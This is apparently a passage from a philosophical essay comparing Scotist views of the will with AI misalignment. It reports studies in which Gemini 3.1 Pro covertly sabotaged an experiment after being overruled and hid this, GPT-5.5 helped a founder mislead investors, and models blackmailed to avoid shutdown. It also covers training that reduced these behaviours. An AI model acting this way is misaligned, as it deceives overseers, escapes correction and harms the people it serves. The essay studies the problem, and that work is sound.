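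Aquinas's account of Lucifer may fit some of the other cases. A model that condemns an act as an observer might fail to consider the rule against it while working on a task. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. When a model helps a user do harm, they ask whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and went ahead, because the two failures need different safeguards. They look for the answer in the model's written reasoning, but warn that this reasoning may not reflect why it acted.

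One of their scenarios shows how hard it is to tell whether a model recognised the wrongdoing it helped with. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked for a fictional company founder who was hiding a payment to himself from his investors. In one run, it helped him mislead them and never mentioned fraud, though it later refused to falsify the approval of the payment. In a second run, it recognised that the investors would be misled and refused to send them the notice. In a third, it helped at first, then found stronger evidence and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. The model was therefore capable of recognising the problem, but that does not prove that it did so in the first run.

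### When the motive is not selfish

Lynch and colleagues tested 14 recent models from six companies, and the hypothetical angel is a very poor model of one of their results. In the scenario that produced it, a model worked as a research agent at an AI laboratory. It had objected to an experiment that it believed would take away another model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project's leader had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of them. Several other models also interfered, but they nearly always told the team.

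The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and had adjusted this one while testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The numbers are therefore weak evidence of which company's models are safest. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test. Even so, the scenario shows that a model can deceive people for a reason other than its own advantage. The hypothetical angel would have no reason to protect another agent unless it gained by doing so.

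A lack of moral motives probably does not explain every dangerous AI system. Gemini, for example, acted on what looks like a moral concern but disregarded honesty and the people entitled to make the decision. Scotus might have said that its desire needed moderation, because covert sabotage is the wrong means even to a good end.

### Four agents compared

The table compares the two angels with a machine that must maximise some arbitrary goal and with a language model after training. The answers about blame follow Scotus, who thought people deserve blame only for what is in their power.

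| Agent | Must it follow its judgement? | Does it seek its own good? | Can it restrain itself? | Can it be blamed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical angel | Yes, its judgement of what is most to its advantage | Yes, as its final goal | No | No |
| Lucifer | No | Yes, and more than he should | Yes, but he does not | Yes |
| Maximiser of an arbitrary goal | Yes, its judgement of what best serves the goal | Only as a means, if at all | No, though it can wait if waiting serves the goal | No |
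| Trained language model | Unclear, since its conduct can contradict its stated moral judgement | Sometimes it appears to, but often for an assigned goal | It can turn down a harmful means to its goal, but perhaps could not have done otherwise | Only if it could have done otherwise |

The hypothetical angel and the maximiser differ only in what they seek, so the angel is a good model of how a maximiser chooses but not of its goal. The angel is a weaker model of today's language models, which do not seem to have one fixed goal that explains everything they do.

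If the machine is not to blame, its makers may be, since they gave it the inclinations it acts on, just as God gave the angel its inclinations. But Kirby and Danks point out that developers often cannot predict what their systems will do, and usually want them to find solutions nobody has thought of. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when neither the makers nor the machine seems responsible for the result.

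### Supplying the missing affection

Giving a machine something like the affection for justice could mean giving it another goal, limiting how it pursues its existing goals, or giving it a power of self-restraint. Scotus's texts offer some support for each, since he describes the affection for justice as an inclination, as a restraint, and as the will's own freedom.

Another goal would work like the extra 4 that made the angel return the purse. The goal would not depend on penalties, but a large enough gain could outweigh it. The machine might also misunderstand justice, or pursue it as ruthlessly as any other goal.

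A limit rules out certain means, however much they would achieve. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* allows that an agent might be so averse to seeking power that it would not do so even when power would serve its other aims. Chin describes related proposals. Engineers could design an agent to be indifferent to being interrupted, or build an off switch that works whether or not the agent agrees. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed making the agent uncertain about its goal. It would then have less reason to resist correction, because the person correcting it might know better.

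A limit is closer to the bridle Scotus had in mind, but the agent still has to take the best option the limit allows. If the rule forbids keeping lost purses, a clever agent might take out the money and return the purse. Its designers have to foresee such loopholes or give it some grasp of what the rule is for.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that explanations help with this. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an AI turned down a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal. Its average rate of misbehaviour in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

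Training on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice worked about as well, with far less data. After this training, a model in the blackmail scenario considered using the affair, but rejected the idea and accepted the shutdown. It wrote that having a goal did not justify every means of achieving it. This sounds like a limit on how the model would pursue its goal, though an added goal that outweighed the old one could have produced the same behaviour, and perhaps the same words.

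The training changed the model itself, whereas a penalty would have changed only its situation, so the training is more like giving the angel another motive than fining it. Chin recommends working mainly on the situation, by controlling the goals, information and actions available to an agent. This is a sensible precaution, but Anthropic's results show that changing the agent can also help. Anthropic reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, though it says it cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

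### Could a machine restrain itself?

There is a strong case that no machine could have self-restraint in Scotus's full sense, which requires being able to do otherwise in the same conditions. A computer that runs the same program with the same input, internal state and random numbers does the same thing every time. Adding a rule that stops it before it does something unjust would not change this, because the computer would have to follow that rule too.

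Language models often give different answers to the same question because most of them generate words partly at random, but this is not the freedom Scotus meant. In his comparison, such a model is more like the clay than the potter, because randomness makes other outcomes possible without giving the model control over which one occurs.

The argument depends on a demanding view of freedom. Kirby and Danks note that many modern philosophers think rational agents can be morally responsible even if their actions were completely predetermined. Most of these philosophers still require certain abilities, such as the ability to shape one's own values. A self-driving taxi almost certainly lacks this ability, but that does not show that no machine could have it.

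*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes this approach further. It proposes that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities and has causal control over what it does. It leaves open whether any existing system meets these conditions. One reason to think a machine could is that decision theory, the study of rational choice, can treat an AI system as an agent choosing between options. We explain a chess program's move by saying that it had several legal moves and picked the one it evaluated most highly. Scotus would reply that the program could not have picked a different move in the same conditions, so a machine might have free will by the paper's standard but not by his.

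For safety, it may not matter which standard is right. The people a machine might harm need it to hold back, whether or not it deserves credit for doing so. A machine could do this without a will if it had the functional part of the affection for justice, meaning something that reliably stops it from doing what would best serve its goal when that would be wrong.

Full Scotist freedom might even make a machine less safe, since Lucifer had the power to restrain himself and did not use it. A cautious engineer would probably prefer Anselm's other angel, which has only a will for justice. That angel would be safe, provided it also knew what was fitting.

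But the functional part has to work in situations nobody foresaw, and success in one test is weak evidence that it will. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those scenarios.
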